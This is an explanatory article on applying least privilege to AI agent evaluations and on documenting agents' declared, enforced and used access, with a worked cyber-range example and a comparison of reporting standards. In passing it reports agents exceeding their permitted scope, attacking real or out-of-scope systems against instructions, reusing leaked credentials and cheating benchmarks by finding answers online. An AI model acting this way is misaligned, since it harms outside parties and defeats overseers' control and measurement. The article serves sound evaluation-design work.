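# Least privilege and the documentation of access in AI agent evaluations

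## Background: agents, sandboxes and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and can act over many steps. Depending on which tools its operators connect, it can open files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories test agents to find out what they can do and how they behave. The results depend on both the model and the access the agent had during the test: its tools, network connection, permissions, computing resources, time, and instructions about what was in scope.

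Least privilege is a rule from computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires. In agent testing, the rule matters for safety because an agent with broad access to outside systems can damage them. It also matters for measurement, because readers can't interpret a score without knowing what tools and access the agent had. The subject became urgent in 2026, when agents under test reached real systems or took actions that nobody had authorised. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* describes an example from British government tests.

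In an agent test, "access" means the agent's own access to files, networks and machines, whereas in the related literature on auditing it usually means what the auditor may see of the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, examines how much model access, data and computing power an auditor needs for a meaningful audit.

### How an agent test runs

The simplest test of a language model consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response. Agent tests have more parts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as tests of whether models can use tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve complex problems, such as debugging software. NAAIMES (2026), an international network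 of government AI institutes, lists agent reliability, scaffolding design and sandbox configuration among the additional matters that agent tests involve.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the parts of an agent evaluation. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores some aspect of that attempt. The scaffold, or agent harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs the agent loop.

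Suppose an agent must repair a login system that admits users who leave the password field empty, an example adapted from Anthropic's guide. The scaffold sends the model the task prompt and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, a structured request, in this case to read a file. The scaffold has the request carried out and adds the file's contents to the conversation. The model then requests another action, perhaps an edit, and after that a run of the test programs. The loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or exhausts its budget, the evaluator's limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money, steps, attempts or time. The graders would then check that the repaired program rejects an empty password and that its security log contains the blocked attempt. A second language model might also grade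 the quality of the code.

Throughout this process the model produces only text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that describing an action is different from being able to perform it, which depends on software and permissions. The paper therefore argues that assessments should in many cases cover the complete configuration of model, controller, memory, tools, credentials and environment. An agent with read-only access to a database, for instance, cannot directly change the data.

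The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to other systems and data. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is based on Inspect, an open-source testing framework. In Inspect, the controlling software runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Evaluators can restrict egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) with an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions.

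Anthropic's guide also distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of a trial) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's statements about its access need the same caution, because a network log is better evidence of whether it worked offline.

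Even the number of attempts can change what a score means. The guide distinguishes pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. A reader who does not know the number of attempts and the counting rule could take these for the scores of two different agents.

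A test also has a safeguard configuration, which specifies the refusal training, classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous material) and monitors that are active. An evaluator who switches these off may learn more about what the underlying model can do but less about the product customers use.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The principle of least privilege is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms in computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Many computers then served several users at once, and penetration exercises had shown that users could write programs that obtained unauthorised access to stored information. No complete method existed for building a large system without such flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles drawn from experience instead.

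Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is mainly intended to limit the damage that an accident or error can cause. It also reduces the number of interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it shortens any later investigation because fewer programs could have misused the privilege. These benefits apply even when no program is hostile. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files does less harm if it can write to only one directory.

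Its companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency.

The argument for this default is that its mistakes are easier to detect. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, if an evaluator forgets to put a necessary software repository on an allowlist, the installation fails in the first trial and the evaluator corrects the list. If the evaluator instead blocks a set of forbidden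 sites and forgets one, every trial runs smoothly and the evaluator may never discover that the site is reachable.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles worked best as warnings, not as absolute rules. In their view, a violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should review it carefully to make sure the trouble is either under control or unimportant. An evaluator can therefore depart from least privilege for a good reason, provided the departure is deliberate.

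### Affordances

Evaluators use "affordances" as a broader term than "permissions" for what an agent has at its disposal. An influential source for the term is *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper defines available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system. Its standard example is internet access. In an agent test, an affordance is anything the setting lets the agent do or use, such as a tool, a network route, a credential, computing power or time.

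The framework distinguishes three kinds of capability by the affordances each assumes. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit with the affordances it has now. For a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever else the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

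Adding affordances therefore expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Each test fixes one set of affordances, so no single test can establish what a system could do under every possible set. If an agent fails a task without internet access, for example, the result supports a conclusion about the agent without internet access, and any broader claim requires further argument.

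The idea of reachable capability has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which considers how to establish whether a user named O'Hara could access a particular file. Checking the file's current permissions is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change those permissions, or change who can change them, and so on. Agents raise the same difficulty. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) observes that an AI system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An evaluator who lists only the tools such a system has at the start of a test will understate what it could do by the end.

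Stix and colleagues adopt the 2023 definition of affordances and distinguish affordances from permissions, which determine what a system is authorised to do with them. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Permission to publish is useless to a system that cannot reach the site. The paper recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance, then restricting permissions to the minimum, explicitly on the basis of least privilege. This advice concerns deployed systems, but an evaluator can apply both steps to a test environment.

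### Declared, enforced and used access

An instruction can state a permission that no software enforces, so a description of an agent's access in a test may refer to three different things. Declared access is what the agent could do according to the evaluator's documents or prompt. Enforced access is what the configuration permitted. Used access is what the agent did, as far as the logs record it.

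Suppose the prompt for a test includes the words "no internet". The agent's commands run in a container, a package that holds a program together with the files and settings it needs, and the container's network settings allow outside connections. The declared access excludes the internet, but the enforced access includes it. The evaluator has to check the log to find out whether the used access includes it too. If the log contains no outside connection, the evaluator can report that the agent stayed offline in those trials, but not that it had no internet access. If the log does contain one, the agent went against its instructions, nothing stopped it, and its score may reflect outside help. If the network settings had blocked outside connections, the same attempt would have failed and added no outside help to the score, and the evaluator could still have learned something from it about how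 the agent treats instructions.

Conversely, a prompt may list a tool as available when the configuration blocks it, and the agent then fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many trials of a task, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

A case from CAISI shows how, in ordinary work, agents can get more access than their task requires. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, with internet access so that agents could install packages. The maintainers had since fixed the bugs, so newer versions of the code contained the answers, and some agents looked them up. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded this way in at least 0.1% of logs. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, agents succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in at least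 0.3% of logs. CAISI found these cases by searching old transcripts with an analysis tool built for the purpose, and the benchmark scores alone would not have revealed them.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed reliably recording intrusions instead of preventing them, but noted that computer systems rarely relied on this because a clever attacker can erase the traces stored inside the system. This is a reason to prefer logs that the agent cannot alter when testing agents. An empty log is also good evidence only about the channels that the logging software covered.

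An access record describes in writing the tools, network access, permissions, budgets, safeguards and instructions an agent had in one test. It is most informative when it distinguishes between declared, enforced and used access. Outside readers often depend on a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and they cannot tell the three kinds of access apart unless the card reports them separately.

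### The conflict between measurement and restriction

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. Stix and colleagues associate capability with what a system can do when evaluators elicit its best performance and give it sufficient resources, which may differ greatly from what it does in realistic conditions. If an agent fails because it lacked a software package, a search engine or another hour, the result partly reflects the missing resource. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error is serious because it makes the model look safer than it is. UK AISI notes that evaluators can't easily predict which tools a model will need during a complex task. The institute found existing sandboxes too limiting because some could run Python code securely but didn't give the agent access to the internet or the file system.

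Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have few affordances, because it could misuse or break each one. UK AISI says accidental damage to infrastructure is its primary current concern in agent testing. Sharkey and colleagues also warn against training experiments that give a system unconstrained internet access, or root access (full administrative control) to a supercomputing cluster.

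Broad access can also make an evaluation less accurate, even when it is granted to improve the measurement. NIST points out that being able to execute code gives an agent a highly flexible way to interact with its environment, and therefore many new opportunities to solve a task by unintended means. An agent that does this may get credit for a skill it never used, although too little access may hide a skill it has.

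To apply Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, someone must know what the job requires. This is a reasonable expectation for a program that prints payslips, but an evaluator testing an agent's capabilities often does not know how the agent will approach the task, and may be running the test to find out. In that case, "necessary to complete the job" has no definite meaning until the evaluator has specified a threat model, which states who or what might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources.

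## Deciding what access a test needs from its threat model

An evaluator can work out what access an agent needs by starting from the claim the test should support. The evaluator writes down that claim, names the actor in the threat model and the actor's resources, lists the actions the task requires, grants access for each action, refuses all other access, and records the reason for each grant.

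### From claim to permissions

A claim about what an agent can do is incomplete without its conditions. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". To test such a claim, an evaluator has to replace that phrase with a list of specific tools and access. "An agent that controls one office computer can retrieve a file from another within eight hours" gives more guidance on what to list than "An agent can break into company networks", because it specifies the starting point, the goal and the time limit.

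*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, describes the usual workflow, in which evaluators assess how an AI system could cause harm and then design proxy tasks to estimate its dangerous capabilities. The access a test needs depends on the actor in the threat model. If a criminal uses the agent to break into a network, the agent should have the tools, computing power and stolen passwords that such a criminal could plausibly supply. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes instead that the agent is benign but fallible, and that an attacker can influence it only through material it reads, such as a code repository. To test that threat, the evaluator needs a repository in which to plant instructions, and the agent needs the permissions it would have in ordinary work.

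The list should contain actions, such as "install a Python package", rather than resources, such as "the internet", which permits that action and a vast number of others. An evaluator who goes straight from the task to a familiar resource, without first listing the actions, will probably grant too much access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and some agents used it to target real people and organisations.

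For each action, the evaluator grants the narrowest access that permits it and refuses the rest by default. UK AISI sorts restrictions along three axes, which can serve as a checklist: tooling (which tools the agent has and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out of the sandbox into the host machine) and network (which outside systems it can reach). An evaluator using this checklist could easily miss tools that the model provider runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns in *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its evaluation software, that some providers run web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. It advises evaluators to treat such tools as network access.

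If the reason for granting access is written down, someone can reconsider the decision later. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires an active justification for internet access. A written reason such as "current models do not misuse an open connection" would have shown the evaluators which assumption to recheck with each new model.

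Evaluators also need a threat model for the test itself. *BenchShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting the scoring of agent tests, treats the agent under evaluation and any untrusted code it runs as the adversary. This adversary may issue arbitrary commands, edit files and exploit mistakes in the task's code. On this assumption, the agent should have no access to the scoring program or the reference answer, even if the original threat model doesn't cover cheating.

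Before the evaluation runs begin, someone should solve the task using exactly the access the agent will have. In some of the runs that UK AISI investigated, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended scope to succeed. The institute is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Without such a check, an evaluator who withholds access the task requires may record a capable agent as incapable, or may push it towards unintended routes.

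### Capability, propensity and safeguards

In a capability test, the evaluator asks what a model can do, so the agent should have whatever the actor in the threat model could supply. A recent example is UK AISI's Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for attack exercises) described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network. They started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system with security-testing tools, and had no login credentials for the company's systems. UK AISI disabled the models' safeguards, which suits a claim about what the models can do.

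A propensity test is meant to find out what an agent tends to do when it has a choice, so the agent needs opportunities that its task does not require. If it has no route to an out-of-scope system, its good conduct towards that system is not evidence of how it tends to behave. Least privilege still applies, but the minimum access now includes an opportunity to misbehave, which the evaluator can simulate.

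UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in an environment that contained simulated internet targets outside the permitted scope, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. That reply was also an affordance, and a flat refusal might have produced a different rate. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block this activity, so these rates are for the model without that protection.

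Safeguard tests need the most faithful copy of the real product. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An evaluator who had removed the logged-in accounts as unnecessary privileges could not have discovered the impersonation risk.

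Sometimes the restriction on access is the safeguard under test. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators working inside AI companies examine the restrictions on the companies' own agents and whether the agents can bypass them. Tightening the permissions before such a test would defeat it, and loosening them would produce failures that the real system might not have.

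### A three-machine example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can retrieve a file from a simulated company network within 8 hours and 20 million tokens, with Python packages available. The network consists of an employee's workstation, an internal web server and a file server that holds the target file. The threat actor is a criminal who has taken over the workstation by deceiving the employee and has a model with no working safeguards. The table gives one reasonable set of decisions for this capability test.

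| Item | Grant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | A command line on the workstation | The agent must run programs and connect to the other two machines |
| Browser | None | The agent can fetch the internal web pages from the command line |
| Network | The three machines and a package server | The target and every necessary service are there |
| Package source | A frozen copy of selected Python packages, fresh for each run | The claim includes packages but not the internet |
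| Credentials | The employee's ordinary login, with a new password for each run | The criminal controls this employee's account |
| User rights | Ordinary user on the workstation, no account on the servers | Gaining further rights is part of what the test measures |
| CPU and memory | 4 processor cores and 16 GB, with no graphics processor | This resembles an office computer |
| Attempts | 10 runs, each on a new copy of the network | The evaluator wants a success rate, not a single demonstration |

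Several of these decisions depend on details of the simulated company. If the internal website worked only in a full browser, the agent would need one, though the browser could still be limited to the three machines. The lack of a graphics processor matters if the intended route involves guessing a password from a stolen hash (a scrambled form of the password), because graphics processors make this much faster. A criminal could rent one, so the evaluator should either provide one or record that the claim covers only attackers who work on the captured machine.

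Limiting user rights helps contain an agent but can interfere with what the test measures. METR recommends a strict mode for any evaluation that can run in it, in which a program cannot gain privileges it did not start with. In this test, that could stop the agent from exploiting a faulty program on the workstation to become its administrator, which may be a legitimate route. If the threat model includes that route, the evaluator could build each company machine as a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could then take over the workstation without gaining control of the host.

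Test designers need to choose how much CPU and memory to request, even when the amounts seem unimportant, because the software otherwise applies defaults. In one of METR's configurations, a container gets half a processor core and 2 GB of memory if its author requests neither. An agent might then fail because a program ran out of memory, and its score would reflect the default setting.

Evaluators should base time and token limits on the claim being tested, because these limits can change the result. In Zero Energy, a larger and better defended network, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. An 8-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures without any change in the model.

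An agent's repeated failure is stronger evidence that it can't do a task when the test includes more runs. If the agent fails in all 10 runs, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Thirty failures in a row would lower this bound to about 10%. The threat model determines which statistic matters. A criminal who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is appropriate. If the company would detect and expel the criminal after one failure, the single-attempt success rate matters instead.

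An evaluator can use the same network for the other kinds of test by granting different access. For a propensity test, the evaluator could add a fourth simulated machine that belongs to a supplier, make it easy to enter, and tell the agent that it is out of scope. For a safeguard test, the evaluator would restore the real product's classifiers and monitors and have a person try to make the agent retrieve the file.

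### Python packages without the internet

The agent in the example needs to install Python packages, which are usually downloaded from a public index called PyPI. Open internet access would meet this need, but the evaluator could also copy the packages on a fixed date and host them on a small server inside the simulated network. The usual installation commands can still work once the evaluator points them to the local server.

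Using the copy instead of a live connection gives every run the same package versions, so a difference between two scores cannot come from an update released between them. The evaluator can also choose the copy's date, which matters because new versions sometimes contain the answer. CAISI found this when agents on SWE-bench Verified looked up fixes in later versions of the code. The agent also has no connection it could use to attack an outside system.

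An allowlist containing only PyPI would be a weaker solution. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that such restrictions do not stop an agent from sending data to a permitted host, for example by uploading it to a package index. METR's software can limit the agent to requests that normally only read data, but the agent can still send information out in a request's address or headers.

Each run should have its own copy of the server because a shared one might keep an earlier agent's changes. If one agent replaced a package with an altered version, later agents would install it. Starting each run from the same original prevents this.

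A frozen package copy may lack a package that a resourceful agent would want, and some packages download further files from elsewhere during installation. Both problems cause visible failures, which the evaluator can find in the logs and fix before repeating the runs. The harder problem is that a real intruder can also use the internet to read security bulletins, look up error messages and find published attack code. If the threat model includes those activities, the evaluator has to list them as separate actions and provide for them separately, perhaps with a dated collection of documentation.

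### What separate runs share

An evaluator who gives ten runs the same account, cache or database has given each agent access to whatever the others leave there. This access will not appear in a list of tools, but it can decide the result. In the incident UK AISI reported, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) says in its account of the same test that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public.

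Sharing undermines the statistics as well as the containment, because the formula for pass@k and the calculation about ten failures both assume independent attempts. If the agent in run 4 finds the file server's password in a note from run 3, the evaluator learns little from its success about how often a newly started agent would succeed. In the three-machine example, each run therefore gets new passwords and a new random string in the target file, so an agent cannot earn credit by repeating an earlier answer.

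A credential also grants access to everything its owner can reach. A token supplied for downloading one private project may give access to others, so the evaluator should list both what the token permits and why the agent has it. Some credentials are best kept outside the sandbox. In METR's system, a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model, and the provider's key is never in the environment where the agent runs commands.

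Completely separating runs is difficult when agents have internet access. METR's software prevents one run's sandbox from connecting to another's, but all the sandboxes reach outside websites from a single public address. If one agent causes a website to block that address, the others may lose access too. An evaluator who finds a cluster of failed downloads should check for this before attributing the failures to the model.

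### Stating the scope in the prompt

Network isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", as METR puts it. In the three-machine example, the agent can reach the package server because it needs to install packages. Without an instruction, it could reasonably treat the server as another target. The prompt should therefore list the three company machines as targets, state that the package server is for downloads only, and forbid any attempt to leave the simulated network.

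UK AISI's incident shows that an otherwise careful prompt can leave a gap. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI has said that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. The omission also makes the agents' conduct harder to interpret, because an agent that attacks a system after an ambiguous instruction may have misunderstood the instruction rather than disobeyed it.

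Naming a target may not be enough to identify it. OpenAI describes another test, run by the security company Irregular, in which a fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and one exploited the real website. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving network addresses as well as names in the prompt and by using domain endings reserved for testing, such as ".test".

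A scope instruction declares what an agent may access but does not enforce it. Help Net Security reports that when UK AISI narrowed the prompt in the supply-chain simulation to limit the agent to named local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet targets. An evaluator needs both a scope instruction, to make the agent's behaviour interpretable, and a network restriction, to prevent harm when the agent ignores the instruction.

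### Does restriction make tests unrealistic?

The main objection to this procedure is that real attackers do not work under least privilege. They search the web, download tools and rent servers, so an agent without these resources may fail at a task it could do for a criminal. UK AISI said it allowed internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It has also said that many of its evaluations require outside services it does not control, such as code repositories and third-party tools. An evaluator who has to predict every such need will miss some.

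The results on the Zero Energy range are good evidence that restricting a model's access need not hide a strong capability. UK AISI ran every attempt with the internet off, according to a statement quoted in Mathur's Hindustan Times report, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The models built or repaired their own tools when they needed them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

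A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, so the result applies to an attacker who already has some internal access. UK AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and these runs don't show whether internet access would have helped it.

The objection therefore has much more force against failures than against successes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success at a task establishes a lower bound on what the system can do. An agent that succeeds with restricted access didn't need the missing resources, but one that fails might have succeeded with them. Developers who want to show that a model is safe usually rely on failures.

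Unrealistic conditions can also make an agent look more capable. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and UK AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that older capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent searches for hidden data, represent defensive monitoring poorly. Open internet access can also inflate a score if the agent finds a published solution. An evaluator who objects that a test is unrealistic should therefore say which condition is missing and whether its absence probably raises or lowers the score.

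One reply to the objection is to simulate the outside services. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), which applies lessons from the analysis of malicious software to agent tests, recommends giving the agent interfaces like those of real products while controlling irreversible actions. For example, a simulated payment service could accept a request and transfer no money. This works well when the evaluator knows which services matter, but fails when the agent would have used one that nobody thought to simulate. It can also fail in propensity tests because the agent may notice the simulation. *Evasive Intelligence* points out that files, process lists, clocks and network connections can reveal that a test is under way. UK AISI considers agents' awareness of being tested the main limitation of its supply-chain results.

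A staging system, a private copy of a real platform that its owners use for testing, is more realistic. For two weeks, UK AISI had models search a staging version of its own research platform for configuration errors. The models found real ones, including a flaw that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Only evaluators who own the platform or have its owner's cooperation can use this option, so it cannot replace the public internet.

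Allowlists preserve access to real services while excluding most of the internet. They suit tasks with a few stable dependencies, but the evaluator still has to predict which hosts the task needs, and even one download may use several. Allowlists are also coarse. If an evaluator permits a large code-sharing website so that the agent can get one tool, the agent may also find solutions to the task there and may be able to contact the site's users.

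The most direct reply is to measure the effect of restriction by running the same model on the same task with and without the extra access. In the three-machine example, suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 10 restricted runs and 6 of 10 permissive ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 21 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 72 points, which is too wide to tell whether internet access helped. With 100 runs under each condition and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 17 and 43 points.

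Even a precisely measured difference between restricted and permissive runs combines the effects of legitimate research and of any answers the agent found online. Evaluators would have to read the transcripts to separate the two. The permissive runs also reintroduce the danger the restriction was meant to remove. METR suggests that in high-risk runs a person should review the agent's actions as they happen and be able to stop the run, but this could slow an eight-hour test considerably and may alter the agent's behaviour.

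Paired runs are therefore most useful on tasks where broad access can do little harm, and their results may not transfer to dangerous tasks, where the answer matters most. If the agent in the example fails every restricted run and the evaluator judges the permissive runs too risky, the evaluator can report that the agent failed with packages and without live internet access, but this does not show that a criminal with an ordinary internet connection would fail too.

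## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

When an agent fails "without live internet access", the result is useful to readers only if the report states that condition and the evaluator can support it. Written standards for evaluation reports could make such statements routine. The three standards compared below require much information about tools, prompts or scoring, but none has a separate entry for the agent's network access or permissions. An evaluator could complete every item without telling readers whether the agent was online.

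### Three standards compared

STREAM is a voluntary standard for model reports, also called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. Reviewers give each criterion no, half or full credit, based only on information in the model report itself. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies these criteria to three reports from spring 2025.

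For an agent test, a report gets half credit on elicitation (the methods used to bring out a model's abilities) if it describes the prompts, scaffold and tools and at least outlines the execution environment. Evaluators who used an open-source scaffold only need to name it. For full credit, they must add more detail and state the resource limits, such as the maximum time or number of tokens. Other criteria cover the safeguards that were active, any attempts to bypass them, and the number of runs. The report must also give results under different conditions, such as different tool access, or state that nobody tested this.

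Under STREAM, a report that compares the model with human participants must state how much time they had and what resources they could use, such as the internet, to earn even half credit. It needs to give the model's own time or token limit only for full credit. A report could therefore earn half credit on both criteria without disclosing whether the model had ten minutes or ten hours.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is mainly for people who build and assess benchmarks. Under the checklist, builders should specify tool versions in the prompt, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. The 13 reporting items include open code and data, known flaws, statistics and baselines, but none covers network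 access, permissions, budgets or safeguards. This is partly due to the checklist's purpose, since whoever runs the benchmark later will choose the model's safeguards and often its budget.

The European Union's standard is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. The EU's AI Act imposes the duties, but providers can choose whether to sign the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may use other appropriate methods to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but signing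 is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must describe how the provider conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across evaluation settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For an agent, these can be transcripts of whole runs.

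Such samples can reveal access that the written description omits, such as a download from a public website, but five are too few to rely on. If an agent used an outside connection in 10 of 100 runs, five runs chosen at random would have only about a 42% chance of including at least one of those ten. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect something was missing.

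The Code also requires a description of "the access and other resources" that evaluation teams received. This means the evaluators' access to the model, not the agent's access to files and networks. A provider could meet this requirement by stating that its team had the model version with the fewest safeguards, 20 working days and enough computing power. Information about whether the agent could reach the internet would have to go in the general description of how the provider conducted the test.

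Other parts of the Code require providers to test models with scaffolding and tools that match their expected use, and to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant malicious actors. Providers must also update the Model Report if new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. The AI Office can't judge whether a test met these conditions unless it knows what access the agent had.

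| Standard | Author and legal force | Requirements on test access | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 (August 2025) | McCaslin and colleagues; voluntary | Half credit: tools, scaffold, outline of the environment, active safeguards. Full credit: also time or token ceilings and more detail | No separate criterion for network routes, permissions, sandbox hardware or human help during a run |
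| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (July 2025) | Zhu and colleagues; voluntary | Tool versions, isolation from answers, clean and frozen environment, open code and data | No reporting item for network access, permissions, budgets, safeguards or human help |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (July 2025) | Samwald and colleagues; a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with binding duties | Conduct, scoring and elicitation of each relevant evaluation; at least five random samples; resources of the evaluation teams | No separate entry for the agent's network, permissions, time limit or human help |

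American guidance is at an earlier stage. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2, by 31 March 2026 and observed that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and offers findings on agent reliability.

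### What a sufficient entry contains

An evaluator can build most of an access record from these standards. STREAM covers the threat model, model version, safeguards, tools, scaffold and resource ceilings. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist adds software versions, a frozen environment and the removal of leftover data. The evaluator has to add the network, permissions, scope instructions and human help, which should already be in the list of access decisions made before the test. Each record should cover one configuration, so a second set of runs with internet access needs its own record.

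A good entry is specific enough that someone with access to the system could prove it wrong. One example is "Internet: none, checked before each run from all four machines", because another person could repeat the check and get a different result. "Sandboxed" is too vague, since sandboxes differ in what they permit.

The network entry should include routes both inside the test environment and out of it. Zhu and colleagues found an unintended internal route in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. In one type of attack, the agent had to make a vulnerable application contact a forbidden server. The scoring program checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent could contact it directly because both were on the same internal network. When they closed this route, success rates fell by 10%. A report that said only "no internet access" could have been accurate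 without revealing this route.

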